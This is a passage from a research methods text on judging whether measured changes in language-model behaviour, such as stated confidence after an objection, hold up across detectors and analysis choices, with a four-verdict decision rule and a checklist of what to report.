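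*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied entry conditions to ten published studies, mostly in business research. One AI agent listed the possible analytical choices, and another rated their validity before anyone had seen an estimate. A third ran the valid specifications, and a fourth checked the work. For each study, the paper reports the share of valid specifications that kept the direction of the published result and the share that also kept its statistical significance. In one study, all of them kept the direction but only 30% kept the significance. In another, 22% kept the direction and none kept the significance.

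These figures depend heavily on the validity ratings. In three of the ten studies, the agent rejected a choice behind the study's own main result. Human experts disagree about validity too. Rohrer and colleagues describe two research groups that ran specification curve analyses on the same three datasets about teenagers' use of digital technology. One found at most a small link with well-being, while the other found a substantial negative link between girls' social media use and their well-being.

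A researcher could therefore also adjust the entry conditions to get a preferred result. Fixing them before scoring prevents this, though it doesn't make them correct. Linde and colleagues suggest having independent experts review the whole set of specifications in advance.

### A decision rule with four verdicts

Before scoring, the researchers write down the property that their claim is about and which detectors are meant to measure it. They also decide on the smallest change that they would consider important. A detector then has to meet four conditions, whose thresholds here are only examples:

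- It scores the answer that the claim is about.
- It gives a usable score for at least 90% of the replies in each condition.
- It reacts in the right direction to an edit that should change the score, and by a similar amount in both conditions.
- Irrelevant features, such as apologies, shift the contrast by less than a quarter of the smallest important change.

The researchers run every defensible specification for the detectors that pass, and apply the following rule to each property.

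| Verdict | Results from valid detectors | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stable across valid detectors | At least two detectors with different likely errors agree. Every interval excludes 0 on the same side, and the largest standardised change is at most twice the smallest. | The property changed in this direction, by roughly this much. |
| Stable in direction but not size | The same, but the sizes differ by more than a factor of two. | The property changed in this direction. |
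| Specific to one measure | Every interval for one detector excludes 0 on the same side. No other valid detector consistently shows a change in that direction. | This measure changed. |
| Undecided | Any other pattern. | No claim about direction. |

The rule requires every specification to agree because a majority is easy to produce by adding near-duplicate specifications. To guard against the same problem, the detectors must also be likely to make different errors, since detectors with correlated errors add little evidence.

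Because the rule is this strict, a single noisy detector can block a verdict of "stable", so a researcher who wanted to cast doubt on a finding could include one deliberately. Researchers can reduce this risk by estimating each detector's margin of error in advance and excluding any detector that couldn't detect the smallest important change. Noise also makes standardised changes smaller, so the limit of a factor of two is only a rough guide.

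The rule can still give the wrong verdict. If every valid detector shares an artifact that none of the controls tested for, an effect will look stable when it isn't real.

### The verdict on the invented study

The claim that "confidence falls after an objection" doesn't name a property, so the researchers have to consider the possible meanings separately.

If "confidence" means the model's own estimate of its chances, the relevant detectors are stated confidence and the token score. Stated confidence falls by 7 to 9.5 points in all four specifications, with a margin of about 3 points. The 10 unreadable replies can't explain this fall. Even if the model had stated 100 in all of them, the average fall without the length correction would be (190 × 8 − 10 × 12)/200 = 7 points.

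The token score rises instead, so the verdict is "specific to one measure". The verdict would be the same if the token score failed an entry condition, because only one valid detector would remain.

If the researchers mean hedging in the model's wording, the verdict is "undecided". The original hedge list fails the last entry condition because it counts apologies, and the judge may fail for the same reason. The masked list may pass, but its interval includes 0.

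If they mean readiness to act, they have no valid detector, because they never offered the model the option of abstaining.

The results therefore support the claim that confidence falls only if "confidence" means stated confidence. A more precise claim would be that, with this prompt, the model's stated confidence is 7 to 9.5 points lower when it answers a question again after an objection than when it first answers it.

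### What to report

A reader should be able to apply the decision rule again and reach a different verdict if they disagree with one of the choices. That requires the following information:

- **The claim:** the property, the detector, the two conditions and which answer the score belongs to.
- **The plan:** the entry conditions, the smallest important change and the decision rule, with the date when the researchers fixed them and any later changes.
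- **Every detector tried:** its version, its settings and its results on the entry conditions. For a judge, this includes the exact model and prompt.
- **Every detector dropped:** the reason, when the researchers made the decision, and the contrast if they had already computed it.
- **Every specification:** its estimate and interval, and which choices drive the spread.
- **Missing scores:** the share in each condition and how the researchers handled them.
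- **Token scores:** the details that Kim and Kang recommend, especially the full text before the scored answer.
- **Human labels:** how many there are, how the researchers chose the replies, whether the labellers knew the condition and how often they agreed.
- **The data:** the original outputs, the score for each reply and the code.
- **The verdict:** one for each property, including any that are undecided.

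For example, the entry for the original hedge list might read, "Version 1 of the hedge list gave a change of +19 points. We dropped this version after seeing the result because it counted apologies as hedges."
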